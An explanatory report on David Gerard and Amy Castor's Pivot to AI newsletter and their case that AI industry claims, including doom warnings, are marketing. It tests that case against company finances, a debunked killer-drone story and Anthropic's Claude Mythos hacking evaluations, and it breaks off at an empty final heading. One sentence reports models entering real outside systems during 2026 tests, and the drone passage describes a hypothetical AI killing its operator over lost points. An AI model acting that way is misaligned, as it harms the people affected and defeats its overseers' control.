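# Pivot to AI: David Gerard and Amy Castor's case that AI claims are marketing

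## What is Pivot to AI, and where did it come from?

Pivot to AI is a newsletter and website about the failings of the artificial intelligence industry. David Gerard and Amy Castor, writers known for criticizing cryptocurrency, started it in 2024, and Gerard now also releases it as a podcast and video essays. It consists of short, mocking news items, and readers fund it through monthly donations.

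The site's jokes rest on Gerard and Castor's argument that the AI boom repeats the crypto boom, often with the same investors, and that much of what the industry tells the public about AI is marketing, including its warnings that AI could end humanity. They set this out at length in two joint essays in 2023. This account draws on those essays, Gerard and Castor's blogs, interviews and outside coverage, not on the site's posts.

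### Two critics of crypto

Gerard is an Australian systems administrator, born in Perth in 1967, who lives in London and has edited Wikipedia since its early days. His first book, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017), criticized Bitcoin and the blockchain, the shared ledger on which Bitcoin and its imitators record who owns what, by comparing what promoters had promised with what had happened. Gerard answered the claim that Bitcoin would do away with the misconduct of banks by pointing to the long run of hacked exchanges, and he found no sign that it had lifted people out of poverty, as promised. He described "smart contracts", which are programs that run on a blockchain, as neither smart nor contracts in law. One chapter, which he reprints on his blog, covers a song that the musician Imogen Heap released by blockchain and gives its total sales in the title as $133.20.

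*Libra Shrugged* (2020) covered a single project, Facebook's plan for its own currency, and central banks' reactions to it. Gerard's blog is still named after the first book.

Castor had written for Bitcoin Magazine, a pro-cryptocurrency publication. Its undated author page, *Amy Castor*, lists 103 posts and describes a full-time freelancer who "enthusiastically follows Bitcoin and Ethereum" and had written about technology for nearly two decades. The articles are ordinary trade reporting, though not uncritical. In one, Castor went through the new share prospectus of Bitmain, a cryptocurrency mining giant, under a headline that called the offering a possible gamble for investors.

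By early 2023, Gerard and Castor were covering a crypto collapse. FTX, one of the largest exchanges, had filed for bankruptcy the previous November, and lenders and banks with crypto business were failing after it. Gerard files a run of posts from those months, headed "Crypto collapse", under Castor's name. They cover the lenders Celsius and Voyager, Silvergate and Signature Bank, and the exchange Bittrex. The pair earned their standing as critics through this slow work on bankruptcy filings and regulators' complaints. That standing does not necessarily carry over to AI. Judging whether a piece of software is useful, or might one day be dangerous, takes different evidence from the court filings that can settle whether an exchange has its customers' money.

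### From one essay to a newsletter

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same month that FTX collapsed. Seven months later there was less crypto news, and Castor and Gerard (2023), in *Crypto collapse?*, used that as their excuse for changing the subject: "Crypto's pretty quiet — so let's give it a try ourselves!" The essay appeared on Gerard's blog on 3 June under the full title "Crypto collapse? Get in loser, we're pivoting to AI". In start-up language, to pivot is to drop one product and try another. The joke was that crypto companies and their investors were pivoting to AI, so their critics would too.

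The piece is long, angry and funny. It moves from the phrase "artificial intelligence", which Castor and Gerard regard as a marketing term for unrelated technologies, to lawyers who filed citations invented by ChatGPT, striking screenwriters, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Readers tend to miss a concession among the insults. Castor and Gerard wrote that the technology "is interesting and does things", since chatbots could not cause the trouble they do without producing plausible text. The two objected to what people claimed about the technology and to who stood to profit.

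Gerard and Castor ended the essay by promising to return to crypto next time. Instead they wrote about AI again, possibly in part because of reader interest. The first essay drew 27 comments on Gerard's blog, where the "Crypto collapse" instalment three weeks earlier had drawn none. The second, "Pivot to AI: Pay no attention to the man behind the curtain", appeared on Castor's blog on 12 September 2023. It covered the industry's funding, the poorly paid workers who label data and rate answers behind the scenes, machine-generated spam, and bitcoin miners looking for a new use for their hardware.

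The blog reused "Pivot to AI" as a heading. Gerard lists two more posts under it from 18 and 21 November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who was back in the job within days. The first was titled "Replacing Sam Altman with a very small shell script". Gerard (2024) added another, *Pivot to AI*, on 11 April. In it he covered chatbot errors and dwindling investor money, and explained that "Amy is still busy, so David wrote this one up."

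That made four posts under the heading in seven months. On 24 June 2024 Gerard announced "Pivot To AI: the site", with a one-line pitch: "Web 3 Is Going Great, but it's AI." He was referring to Web3 is Going Just Great, a site run by the researcher and writer Molly White. "Web3" was the crypto industry's name for an internet rebuilt on blockchains, and White collects examples of such projects failing to live up to their promises. A running log like this builds its case by accumulating failures, whereas an essay has to make its case in one sitting, and the log has no natural place for the projects that worked.

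In October 2024 The Edict, an Australian podcast, introduced Gerard as co-editor of the newsletter. By then AI was displacing his older subject, crypto. When he put his crypto blog on video in March 2025, he titled the notice "CRYPTO INTERRUPT" and added, "How dare they pull me back in again!" He returned to the podcast in February 2026 for *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard*. The episode page describes Pivot to AI as a newsletter "now also available as a video essay or podcast" and lists a link for the latest foolishness from the AI bubble "every weekday".

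The message has hardly changed in that time. Stupid Sexy Privacy, a podcast about online privacy, introduced an undated interview with Gerard by summarizing his position that the AI bubble, like crypto, is a scam backed by venture capital. Gerard summarized a February 2026 blog post as "AI is still Crypto 2." These later statements give only Gerard's position, so the essays of 2023 are the best guide to what he and Castor argued together.

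### The items, the slogan and the money

The April 2024 blog post, published ten weeks before the site opened, was already a news round-up. Gerard summarized stories under punning headings, most in a paragraph or two, and ended each with the outlet's name in square brackets. A games company had told a magazine that it paid an "AI artist" $90,000 for card art, and the art had extra fingers and misplaced limbs. A firm was selling professional investors lie detection by voice analysis, which Gerard calls pseudoscience. A summit the previous autumn had offered "ultimate skill mastery" and taught people how to write chatbot prompts.

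The best of these items shows how the method works. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI and Meta were readying models capable of "reasoning". Gerard went through the article paragraph by paragraph, noting how much of the headline's claim remained. In the fourth paragraph the companies were still "hard at work" on the problem, and halfway down Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called reasoning a "big missing piece". This is hard to fault as criticism of a newspaper story, but it was less useful as a guide to the technology, since OpenAI released a model built to reason through problems that September. The method tests a claim's wording when it is made, and the software can change a good deal within months.

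The evidence behind the jokes varies in quality. Most items link to press reports, so readers can check them. Castor and Gerard also published details that didn't help their thesis. Their first essay ends with a correction saying they had misdescribed how a Texas professor came to accuse students of cheating. For the second, they asked the software company GitHub about its coding assistant and printed its answer that it encourages its own programmers to use it. They added that other coders they knew found it saved them work. But readers can't weigh the evidence for the lead story of April 2024, that chatbot errors were getting worse. Gerard said it came from a vision in a dream "and certainly not from any nameable person", backed by several others in the field who also went unnamed.

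The newsletter's slogan began as a joke about Bitcoin, before the newsletter existed. In June 2023 Castor and Gerard were offering their patrons stickers that read "Bitcoin: It Can't Be That Stupid", the response of a newcomer who has just heard how Bitcoin works and assumes there must be more to it. The AI version, which appears among the links for both of Gerard's interviews on The Edict, adds an enthusiast's retort: "It can't be that stupid, you must be prompting it wrong." A prompt is the request that a user types into a chatbot, and the line makes fun of defenders who answer every report of a bad result by blaming the user. It is a good joke, but the retort is sometimes correct, because the wording of a request does change what a chatbot produces.

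Readers pay for all this mainly through Patreon, which collects regular pledges for writers and artists. Both 2023 essays open with "Send us money!" and a link to each author's page. On the blog, Gerard offers early access to unfinished work from $5 a month, with a $100 corporate rate "for your analyst newsletter budget". He also sells signed copies of the books there. In summer 2024 he announced a video question session for the people "who send us money every month just to write good".

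The arrangement frees Gerard and Castor from any need to please AI companies. It also gives them a financial interest in criticizing AI, though a small one by the industry's standards, because their income comes from people who enjoy such criticism. A column admitting that a product had turned out well would appeal less to those readers. Gerard and Castor judge other people's claims by asking who profits if the public believes them, so readers can reasonably ask the same about theirs.

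### Some terms

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats. A paragraph takes about a hundred rounds. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers to make a chatbot such as ChatGPT. An AI agent is a chatbot with tools that let it run code or use a web browser and act on the results.

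Castor and Gerard call ChatGPT "a stupendously scaled-up autocomplete". That fairly describes the prediction loop but leaves open how good the predictions can get. Predicting the next line of a correct proof may take something a phone keyboard does not have. Castor and Gerard also object to the word "hallucination", the usual term for a false answer that a chatbot presents as fact. They think it is misleading because the program produces true and false answers in the same way.

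Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies, hoping that a few large successes will cover the losses from many failures. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of twenty companies and nineteen of them fail. If its stake in the last one sells for $200 million, the fund has still doubled its money. The sale is a liquidity event, when early investors can turn their shares into cash, usually because a bigger company buys the start-up or because it lists on the stock market. The fund's return depends on the price on that day. Castor and Gerard build much of their case on the fact that this price depends on what buyers believe about a product as well as on what the product does.

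An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. This report uses "doom claim" to mean a public statement that AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale, whether or not the statement is true. In the best-known illustration, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom The Edict quotes in its notes, imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI would make more of them without humans, who might switch it off and whose bodies contain atoms it could use. Gerard's headlines and jokes often mention paperclips because of this example.

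Many of the people who did early work on such scenarios met on LessWrong, an online forum for essays on reasoning and AI. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the danger from advanced AI. Castor and Gerard trace the doom claims of 2023 to him. Effective altruism, a separate movement with many of the same members, tries to do the most good per dollar, and some of its largest donors fund work on AI risk.

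One of those donors was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. In February 2023, while the exchange was in bankruptcy, Gerard published a blog post about effective altruism, FTX and "the future robot apocalypse". So he had written about the AI-risk movement as part of a crypto story four months before the first joint essay.

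## Why do the authors see AI as a repeat of crypto?

"Turns out it's the same grift. And frequently the same grifters," Castor and Gerard wrote near the top of their June 2023 essay. They meant that AI companies, like crypto companies, could make their backers rich by selling shares to the next investor, whether or not customers ever paid enough to cover the costs. It is fairly easy to check whether the same people are involved, because investors like to announce what they fund. The claim about the grift is harder to test. Outsiders had few financial accounts to check it against in 2023, but they have some now.

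### The argument from the money

AI has been through booms before, and the busts that followed are called "AI winters". Castor and Gerard pointed out in September 2023 that the US Department of Defense had funded most of the earlier booms, whereas venture capitalists were funding nearly all of this one. Drawing on press reports, they put venture investment in AI start-ups at more than $40 billion for the first half of 2023, including $11 billion in May. Overall venture funding had halved from the year before. For comparison, the Defense Department was requesting $1.8 billion for AI in its 2024 budget.

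Venture funding matters here because a fund usually has only about ten years to sell its stakes and return money to its investors. A working product helps attract buyers by then, but so does a good story. Castor and Gerard put it more strongly: "The company doing anything useful, or anything that even works, is optional."

A fund that backed a "Web3" crypto project could easily cash out by getting coins, listing them on an exchange such as Coinbase and selling them to the public. AI start-ups don't issue coins, and Castor and Gerard thought many of them did little more than pass customers' questions on to OpenAI. They wondered who would buy such a business. A tech giant or stock market investors might, they thought, if the sale came before enthusiasm for AI faded. Otherwise they saw no exit "beyond finding a greater fool", meaning someone who overpays hoping to resell for even more.

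This explains very well why an investor would exaggerate, but it isn't evidence of whether a given product is any good, because every venture-backed company has investors waiting for a liquidity event. Sequoia Capital, one of the funds Castor and Gerard single out, also needed one when it invested in Google.

Castor and Gerard also saw businesses adding "AI" to their pitches much as companies had added "blockchain" to their names in 2017, when the price of bitcoin was soaring. That year a drinks company called Long Island Iced Tea renamed itself Long Blockchain, and its shares rose 394%. Bioptix, a biotech firm, became Riot Blockchain, and its shares doubled. The businesses pitching AI included crypto miners, who earn coins by running computers around the clock. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, had stopped using miners in September 2022, which left them with piles of idle video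 cards. One miner, Hive Blockchain of Vancouver, took "Blockchain" out of its name and offered its cards for AI work.

Hive is a poor match for the iced tea company, though. Bottling equipment is useless for mining bitcoin, but video cards can run the calculations that train AI models, as Castor and Gerard explain in the same passage. So while the miners may have been desperate, they owned hardware that AI companies wanted.

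### Were they the same grifters?

Some investors and executives have been involved in both crypto and AI. Castor and Gerard list Sequoia, which had published a glowing profile of Sam Bankman-Fried and later deleted it. By June 2023, it had devoted its home page to AI. Paradigm, a crypto venture firm, had widened its focus to include AI. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the crypto company Circle, said that "AI and blockchains are made for each other." Sam Altman had his own cryptocurrency, Worldcoin, which signed people up by scanning their eyes.

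The overlap looks much smaller among workers. Garcia (2025), in *Crypto lost 1,000 jobs to AI since ChatGPT launched*, reported a count by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) showing that about 1,000 workers had left crypto for AI start-ups since November 2022. Crypto companies had gained about as many from other industries, including finance and technology, in the same period. A thousand people is not many for the AI industry, in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, alone employed 5,300 in September 2026.

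The firm that did the counting, a16z, has invested in both crypto and AI. Its crypto arm raised $2.2 billion in 2021 and $4.5 billion in 2022 and holds a stake in Worldcoin, and the firm has also backed AI developers such as Mistral in France. It therefore had a reason to publish a figure that makes crypto look less deserted. It is also a very good example for Castor and Gerard of one investor backing both booms.

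Their claim that "blockchain is out and AI is in" has held up less well. Garcia noted that by October 2025, Bitcoin had set new records and all cryptocurrencies together were worth more than $4 trillion. Speculators had stayed in crypto during the AI boom, and there was enough money for both.

### What customers pay

In September 2023 Castor and Gerard wrote that "End users don't actually want AI-based products." Their evidence was that visits to the ChatGPT website had dropped 10% in June, and that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had gained almost no users from adding AI chat after Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI. This was weak evidence for such an unqualified claim, which turned out to be wrong.

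Anthropic's sales show how wrong this was. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, its annualized revenue went from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 billion a year later and $30 billion in April 2026. A later stock market filing put it at $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Annualized revenue is a recent month or so of sales scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than the past year's sales, and it doesn't show whether the growth will last. Anthropic calculates it from internal data that no outsider has verified. But its recorded revenue is not far behind, at $17 billion for the three months to September, or about $68 billion a year at that rate.

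More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the preceding year, and about 250 had spent at least $10 million. The comparison with crypto is weakest here, because most coins never had customers of this kind, only buyers hoping to resell them. Some of Anthropic's customers are presumably start-ups spending venture capital, and they would cut back if that funding ran out, but it is hard to believe that they account for most of $17 billion in a quarter.

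Castor and Gerard's argument fits the industry's costs better than its sales. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, examined the prospectus that Anthropic published before listing its shares. The company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable. The loss from running the business was $693 million, or about 4% of revenue, and operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

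Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable, citing its cash flow. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, calls it "nowhere near profitable", citing a $42 billion loss for 2025. Both go too far. A company that pays its staff partly in shares can take in more cash than it spends and still make a loss, and Anthropic told investors to expect further losses. But "nowhere near profitable" is too strong, because Anthropic's operations were close to breaking even.

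OpenAI was losing money. 杨 (2026), in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*, a Chinese summary of American press reports, puts its adjusted operating margin at minus 109% for the third quarter of 2026, meaning it spent a little over two dollars for every dollar it took in. The margin had improved from minus 150% the quarter before, but annualized revenue then stayed at about $50 billion for two months, which The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026) reports was nearly 20% below the company's own outlook.

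Both companies need to keep growing, and Anthropic's filing shows roughly how much. It has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, according to EconoTimes. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year from October 2026. Cirrone and Chu (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*, point out that the money from the share sale covers that first year. The bills then rise to an average of about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030, well above what Anthropic was earning in October 2026. Some of the contracts require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use. Anthropic would manage this easily if it kept growing as it had since 2024, but it would be in serious trouble if it stalled as OpenAI did that autumn.

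### The bubble that must burst

Gerard made recognizably the same argument as in 2023 when he appeared on the New Zealand podcast 1/200 on 13 September 2026. The show notes for the episode, *The AI Scam and the Coming Crash*, summarize his position in the host's words. They say that the big companies' LLM business is "not a viable industry", that the bubble "must burst at some point", and that the promoters are prolonging it until they can sell their worthless shares. Gerard expected something worse than a recession to follow.

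Share prices began to fall about three weeks later. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reported that between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, lost 47.5% of its value, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 17.9%. Investors doubted that AI companies could keep up their spending, and credit was getting tighter, much as one would expect from Gerard's account. But Nvidia had also lost its chief executive to a scandal, regulators were reportedly looking into its accounting, and voters had just backed local bans on new data centers. Nvidia's sales were still growing strongly.

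Gerard deserves some credit for predicting the fall, but less than the timing suggests, because a forecast that prices will fall "at some point" is very hard to get wrong. Castor and Gerard had already written in September 2023 that enthusiasm for AI was fading, when Nvidia was worth a little over $1 trillion. By Bomey's figures, it was still worth about $2.8 trillion after the crash, so anyone who sold its shares because of the essay would have missed a large gain.

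The liquidity event that Gerard and Castor could not see in 2023 came in the middle of the slump. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. That is about twice what venture capitalists put into all AI start-ups in the first half of 2023. The shares sold for $83, reached $115 on the first day and closed at $88.91 on the second. So an exit did exist, and for a much more substantial business than Gerard and Castor had in mind. Whether the people who bought at $115 were the greater fools depends on what Anthropic earns over the next ten years. Early investors, who usually have to wait some months after a listing to sell, don't yet know what price they will get.

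If prices fell much further, that would show that investors had paid too much, and it might ruin some of the companies, but it would not show that the technology is useless. British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the late 1840s, but the country kept the railways. When the dot-com boom collapsed, the Nasdaq fell by more than three-quarters between March 2000 and October 2002. Hundreds of internet companies failed, and Amazon's shares lost over 90% of their value. People did come to shop online, as investors had expected, but investors had misjudged how soon that would happen and which companies would profit.

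Bitcoin crashed in 2022 but had climbed to new records by 2025. Castor and Gerard would hardly accept that recovery as proof that they had been wrong about Bitcoin's usefulness, so they can't use a fall in AI shares to prove that they were right about AI.

### A crypto critic who tried the tools

Molly White, whose log of crypto failures was the model for Pivot to AI, published *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* in April 2024. In it, White admits dismissing the technology after a few early tests. White then worried that years of covering an industry that was nearly all hype had made it too easy to assume the next one was the same, and so spent longer with the chatbots. They were decent at proofreading and better at small programming jobs. One wrote a script to convert a list of blogs from one file format to another, and it worked after White changed one file name.

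White found AI tools more broadly useful than blockchains, in roughly the way an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern is useful. White also warned other critics that dismissing AI outright backfires, because readers who have found some use for a chatbot will stop listening. White largely agreed with Castor and Gerard about the money, arguing that a tool that is only "kind of useful" could not support an industry worth a hundred billion dollars.

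White was judging the models of early 2024. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone had combined sales running at about $131 billion a year. Either the tools had become much more than kind of useful, or many customers were overpaying. But White objected mainly to harms that sales figures don't measure and that don't appear in any company's accounts, such as the electricity use, the low pay of the people who label the data, and the junk text filling up the web.

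## Are warnings of AI catastrophe a form of marketing?

Castor and Gerard think that exaggerating the chance that AI will kill people helps companies sell it, because only a very powerful product could be that dangerous. They opened their second essay with a joke by Chris Martin, who had written that talk of existential risk from AI "has the stink of marketing". Martin compared it to Ronald McDonald announcing that he owns a bunker because the next burger might be delicious enough to bring down society.

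Castor and Gerard's first essay makes a narrower argument than the joke does. They wrote that an AI takeover is "not impossible", but that existing technology was not "within a million miles of that". They traced the idea to science fiction about rebellious robots. They ridiculed the career of LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, at some length, but did not think he was running a con. They called him "completely sincere" and said this may be scarier.

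Castor and Gerard accused Sam Altman of using warnings about AI as marketing. By their account, he told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that AI was a risk to humanity's existence, and asked Congress to license large providers such as OpenAI. Around the same time, he was warning that OpenAI would leave Europe if the EU regulated it in ways he disliked. They concluded that he wanted "a pile of money and a regulatory moat around his business". A regulatory moat is a set of rules that protects established firms because newcomers can't afford to meet them. Castor and Gerard added that if people took Altman at his word, they would shut OpenAI down immediately.

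The European threat is their best evidence, since it suggests that Altman wanted rules mainly on his own terms. But the essay also contains evidence against the charge. Gerard and Castor mock Altman for telling the New Yorker in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, that he had stockpiled guns, gold and gas masks in case of a pandemic, a nuclear war or an AI "that attacks us". Someone who was already preparing for hostile AI probably believed at least some of what he later told the Senate, even if it also suited his company.

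### Who paid for the Statement on AI Risk?

At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed and promoted it. CAIS said the statement was meant to open up discussion and show how many experts took such risks seriously.

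Castor and Gerard wrote that CAIS got about 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker tied to effective altruism and funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had made his fortune from Facebook and from Asana, a work-planning software company that was "largely funded by Sam Altman". They concluded that the letter came from "the same small group of tech funders", who wanted the public to worry about science fiction instead of the damage their businesses were doing.

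The evidence supports the early links. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* adds $1.43 million in February 2023, and its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* adds $4.03 million that April. These grants total $10.6 million in the six months before the statement. They don't establish the 90% figure, but they make it believable. Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz* confirms that Moskovitz and Tuna were the main funders. Open Philanthropy began to withdraw soon after the statement, giving CAIS a final $1.87 million "exit grant" in October 2023 that was meant to last about a year.

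The link from Asana to Altman is wrong. Asana's *Raising $50M* (2016) said that Altman led one $50 million round and invested alongside others. Fortune (2016) put Asana's total funding that July at $88 million and listed Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan among the backers. Asana raised another $125 million in 2018, according to its law firm, Orrick (2018), which named the investment firm Generation as the leader of the latest round and did not mention Altman. Even if Altman had funded the whole 2016 round himself, that would have been less than a quarter of the money Asana had raised by the end of 2018.

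Moskovitz didn't need Altman's money. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, he became the world's youngest self-made billionaire in 2011 as a co-founder of Facebook, five years before Altman invested.

Castor and Gerard missed a much more direct connection. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki estimates his stake at 0.8% to 2.5% of the company, worth $3 billion to $9 billion in January 2026, and says he moved $500 million of it into a non-profit vehicle. So the largest private funder of research on AI risk had a financial interest in AI companies, though not through Asana.

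The financial ties have grown since. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, a September 2026 Semafor article, reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, would probably be a main channel for donations from people made rich by the Anthropic and OpenAI stock market listings. The technology site TNW argued that independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on how highly investors valued the companies being examined. That is a serious worry, though funding from Anthropic shares could lead a watchdog either to exaggerate the power of AI or to go easy on Anthropic.

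Even a perfect chain of funding would explain only who paid for the letter, not why people signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's AI, signed just after leaving Google, and Yoshua Bengio signed as a university professor in Montreal. The security expert Bruce Schneier also signed, then qualified his support in a blog post, and Castor and Gerard mocked him for it.

### The drone that killed nobody

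Castor and Gerard did better with the killer-drone story, which was two days old when they published. At a Royal Aeronautical Society meeting in London in late May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator could veto each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator because the vetoes kept it from earning points. Vice reported this under a headline that a drone had gone rogue.

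None of it had happened. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and the society added a note saying that Hamilton had described a thought experiment as if it were a real test. Castor and Gerard laid out the corrections clearly and blamed a press primed for doomsday tales by Yudkowsky's article in Time that March. They also quoted Edouard Harris, who had explained to Yudkowsky that the scenario was hypothetical. Harris himself works on AI safety, so the correction came partly from the side they were mocking.

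The episode is good evidence that journalists will believe a frightening story about AI, but weak evidence about marketing, since nobody was selling the drone. Castor and Gerard also asked why anyone would program an AI that way "in the first place". People who worry about such systems would answer that designers might do it by accident, by rewarding the wrong thing. Fictional examples can't show how likely that is, but there are now real examples of AI systems overstepping. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests.

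### What a motive can prove

Suppose that someone who profits from a warning gives it anyway. How much should a listener believe? The numbers below are purely illustrative.

A listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. A seller who benefits from warning about it would do so 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. A speaker with no stake would give the warning 50% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Out of 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 100.

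| | Seller | Speaker with no stake |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about real dangers | 80 | 50 |
| Warnings about unreal dangers | 540 | 90 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 13% | 36% |

The seller's warning should therefore raise the listener's estimate that the danger is real from 10% to about 13%, and the other speaker's should raise it to about 36%. The difference comes from how much more likely each speaker is to give a warning when the danger is real than when it isn't. That ratio is 80 to 60 for the seller, which makes the seller's warning nearly useless, and 50 to 10 for the other speaker.

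The belief never drops below the initial 10%, because that would require the seller to be more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. So if Castor and Gerard are right about Altman's motives, his testimony is very weak evidence, but the case for taking AI risk seriously is no weaker than if he hadn't testified. A seller's signature on a letter also doesn't weaken the evidence from the other signatures. A listener who heard warnings from both people in the example, and knew they had decided independently, would end up at about 43%.

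This is also why it is worth checking who funds a speaker, directly or indirectly. If a company that gains from the warning secretly pays the "speaker with no stake", the false alarm rate should be higher than 10%, and the warning is weaker evidence.

Most of the disagreement about marketing comes down to whether warnings help to sell AI, because for most products they don't. Newport, a computer scientist, asks readers in *Dear AI Companies* (2026) to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and regretting that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls the AI industry's version "doom trolling". But if Ford really announced this, people would believe it and stop buying the trucks, and nobody would take it for an advertisement. One of Newport's readers made a related point in a reply, that fossil fuel companies had known of the risks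 from their products and gone to great lengths to hide them.

Newport also argues, much as Castor and Gerard did about Altman, that the companies should stop building if they believe their warnings, and are frightening millions of people for money if they don't. The companies would reply that somebody else will build the technology anyway, so it's better for cautious people to get there first. That position is coherent and people can hold it honestly, but it recommends exactly what a company would want to do for profit. Outsiders can't tell from what a company says whether it is motivated by conviction or profit, so it helps if they can test the warning itself.

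### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. The danger it described was hacking rather than extinction, so this was not a doom claim, but the company was warning about its own product in terms specific enough to check.

Anthropic let 40 to 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and the bank JPMorgan Chase, use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic said Mythos had turned weaknesses in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for its previous best model.

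Many people suspected a sales pitch. In *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that the investor Marc Andreessen had asked whether Anthropic simply lacked the computing power for a general launch. The company had been having frequent outages. Andreessen's firm, a16z, backs an Anthropic competitor, so his motives deserve the same suspicion. In an interview with The Tech Report, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"* (2026), Schneier said that many smaller models were just as capable. Yet in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published that same month, he and David Lie called the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness". They complained mainly that Anthropic had published its successes without saying how often the model raised false alarms.

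Then, on 9 June, Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general sale (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus described the pattern as "Scare, hype, release". He pointed out that OpenAI had done the same in 2019 with GPT-2, a much weaker model, and that several people behind that announcement now run Anthropic. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, published by Stratechery, was somewhat sympathetic to the cynics but noted that the public version came with safety guardrails.

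The precedent is a fair reason for suspicion. The release is harder to interpret. A company would sell the model after two months of headlines if it wanted publicity, but also if it was worried about hacking and had used the time to add safeguards and let software makers repair their products.

Better evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model could solve any. AISI also gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. But the network had no defenders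 watching it, and AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target. Mythos also failed a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial system. A month later, a newer version completed that one in three of ten attempts and the company network attack in six, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

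Software maintainers had mixed results. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the model found 271 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in one version of Firefox, 180 of them rated high severity. Mozilla had fixed 20 to 30 a month in 2025. It also noted that an attacker would usually need to combine several such bugs, and that the model repeatedly tried and failed to break through one part of the browser's defenses.

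By contrast, Mythos found exactly one vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. He called Anthropic's announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Curl's developers had already checked the code with other AI tools, which may explain why Mythos found so little. But SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort afterwards found 18 more flaws, including a 25-year-old one that Mythos had evidently missed.

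Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most careful attempt to add this up. Epoch, a research organization, separated finding a flaw from building an attack that uses it. At building attacks, it put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. At finding flaws, it couldn't say how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from money, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use. A start-up called AISLE had shown that small, free models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic advertised. (AISLE sells security software.)

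Anthropic had claimed a leap in both skills. The evidence clearly supports the claim for one and leaves it open for the other, which is more support than most advertising has. The critics were right to ask for the false-alarm rate, but any who assumed the announcement had no substance were wrong. Still, a model that can break into a poorly defended network is far from one that could end humanity, so Anthropic's record on hacking adds only a little credibility to its warnings about extinction.

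### What the warnings cost and what they earn

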